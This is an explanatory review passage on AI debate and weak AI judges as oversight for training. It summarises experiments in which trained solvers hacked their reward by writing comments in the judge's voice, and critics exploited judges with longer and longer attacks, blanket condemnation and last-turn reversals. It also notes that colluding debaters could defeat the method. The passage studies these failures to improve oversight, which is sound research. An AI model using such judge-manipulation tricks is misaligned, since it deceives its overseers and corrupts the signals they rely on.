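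AI juries gain even less from extra jurors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly errors correlate among jurors built on the same model, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). On one test, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At 0.95, seven jurors provide about as much information as one. Errors were still correlated when juries mixed models from different developers.

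### Small checks and one large check

In debate, a person judges one small step instead of a whole argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks is enough to trust a single AI adviser. The person asks for details, checks them, and accepts the claim after enough checks pass. The guarantee depends on knowing beforehand how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out a check wrongly.

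One of their examples is a conference schedule that the AI describes as free of conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random each time, each check has a 95% chance of missing the conflict. It would take 59 checks to bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements in turn would be quicker. By contrast, a standard random test of whether two large tables of numbers have been multiplied correctly exposes a wrong result at least half the time. After five passes, the risk of accepting a wrong result is at most about 3%.

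Longer reviews also reject more true claims. If a person does each check correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake leads them to reject the claim, a true claim survives five checks 95% of the time but 59 checks only 55% of the time. Small checks therefore work well when a false claim must produce errors in many places. An obfuscated argument is hard to check for the same reason as the schedule, because its only flaw is in one place among many.

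Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with AIs in place of humans. They cite a 2020 experiment in which each human judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This result is a reason to doubt methods that assume small steps are easy to judge.

### Training debaters against an AI judge

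Training takes far more judgments than people can supply, so researchers have tested debate training with AI judges. In the 2024 study *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, AI debaters argued about stories, and training them raised the AI judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a lone AI consultant to convince the judge did not produce a similar gain.

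*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task well. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the first model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

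| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who saw the solution alone | 72.6% | fell |
| Judge who also saw a critique | 74.7% | held |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | held |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The gain was only two points, and the statistics probably overstate its certainty, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so wouldn't know when to stop training.

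Without a critic, the solver learned tricks such as writing comments in the voice of the judge. It impersonated the judge in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these tricks did not become dominant, and the judge's verdicts continued to reflect which answers were right.

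When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, a critique alone protected it less well. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the ordinary judge. Training also overrode instructions to give wrong answers, because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

#### Critics that exploit the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critic also exploited the judge by writing longer and longer attacks, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words, which may also keep it from explaining a subtle error. They expect that without such restrictions, debaters will exploit the judge by default.

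In separate tests, the researchers used the correct answers to set the critic's reward but did not show the critic those answers. The critic learned fairly well when it was rewarded for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The theory assumes that a true objection will persuade the judge, but this judge's verdicts were apparently too erratic or too hard to change for that assumption to hold.

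Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found a starker example of this problem. Their debaters, running on the open model Qwen3-30B, argued about difficult problems from a standard mathematics test before a much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Training with debate raised the solver's accuracy more than training in which the solver alone addressed the judge, but less than training that used the correct answers. After about 50 training steps in the four-turn version, however, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions.

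The critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. Sometimes it called the solution correct in its first turn, then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A judge as capable as the debaters took longer to sway but showed the same trend. These results come from a single training run for each setting, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the lone solver.

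So debate training can improve an AI's answers while making its judge worse at telling right from wrong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept the worse judging because they care only about the solver's first answer, which is all that a user would see. They compare the critic to a lawyer who must make the strongest case whatever the facts. That is reasonable if the debate is used only for training. But if people also relied on the critic to check answers afterwards, it would object to every answer, right or wrong.

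#### Whether the critic needs training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) approximated training with a method that needs fewer resources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each of 28 problems, and the researchers favoured those that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection lowered accuracy while raising the judge's approval. This effect disappeared when the judge also saw a critique. Selecting the most damaging critiques, to imitate a trained critic, made no clear difference.

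Kenton's team reached the opposite conclusion, because in their early runs a critic that never learned worked no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible. Over a long training run, a solver can discover a trick that beats such a critic on every problem, whereas selection works on one problem at a time and can't carry a trick from one to the next.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

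A developer could test whether a critic makes a judge's verdicts more accurate before training on them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran this test in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. Their test was fairer than one using ordinary consultancy because the solver defended its own answer instead of an assigned one, and the critic could agree with that answer.

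| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points, not significant |

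(The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the third row was 7.3 points.)

Where the critic helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge still rejected about as many right answers as before. Elasky and colleagues find that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks its objections. Neither condition held in the two pairs that showed no gain. The judges in those pairs did much less checking of their own when they had a critic, which resembles overreliance in people.

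With only five pairs, the pattern could reflect that the more capable models did better. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge, much as the theory predicts. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable gain beyond the first critique. None of these judges' verdicts were used to train a model, so the gains could shrink once a solver or critic learned to exploit the judge.

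### How far AI judges can stand in for people

Of the training experiments described here, only the one by Wen and colleagues tested the result on people, and it did not use debate. All the evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking comes from experiments with AI judges.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected machines to do most of the judging, but they meant models trained to predict human verdicts. Developers could check these models by showing the same debates to people. Kenton's team used an ordinary language model as the judge and didn't compare it with people. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give a practical reason for using AI judges: a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words or word fragments. They would have people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs are trying to win, so two AIs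 already willing to cooperate against the judge could defeat the method.

Training eventually raised approval without raising accuracy, whether the reward came from predicted human ratings or from an AI's verdicts. The tricks that work probably differ between human and AI judges. Few people would accept a solution because it contained a note in their own voice saying that they were convinced. But people get tired, skip steps and have existing opinions on topics such as vaccines, and these weaknesses aren't much of a problem for an AI judge of mathematics.

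GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as people did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, but similar accuracy doesn't show that it can replace people as the judge in training. A debater learns to exploit the particular mistakes of the judge it trains with, and two judges who are both wrong on 30% of claims may be wrong about different ones. A debater trained with GPT-4o as the judge could be harmless to people, or it could have learned nothing about countering the errors they make.

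Mathematics is also an unusually easy test, because each answer is either right or wrong. Developers most need help with tasks such as open-ended research, where a persuasive answer is harder to tell from a good one. A direct test would repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment with a solver trained through debate and count how many of its wrong answers people accept before and after training.
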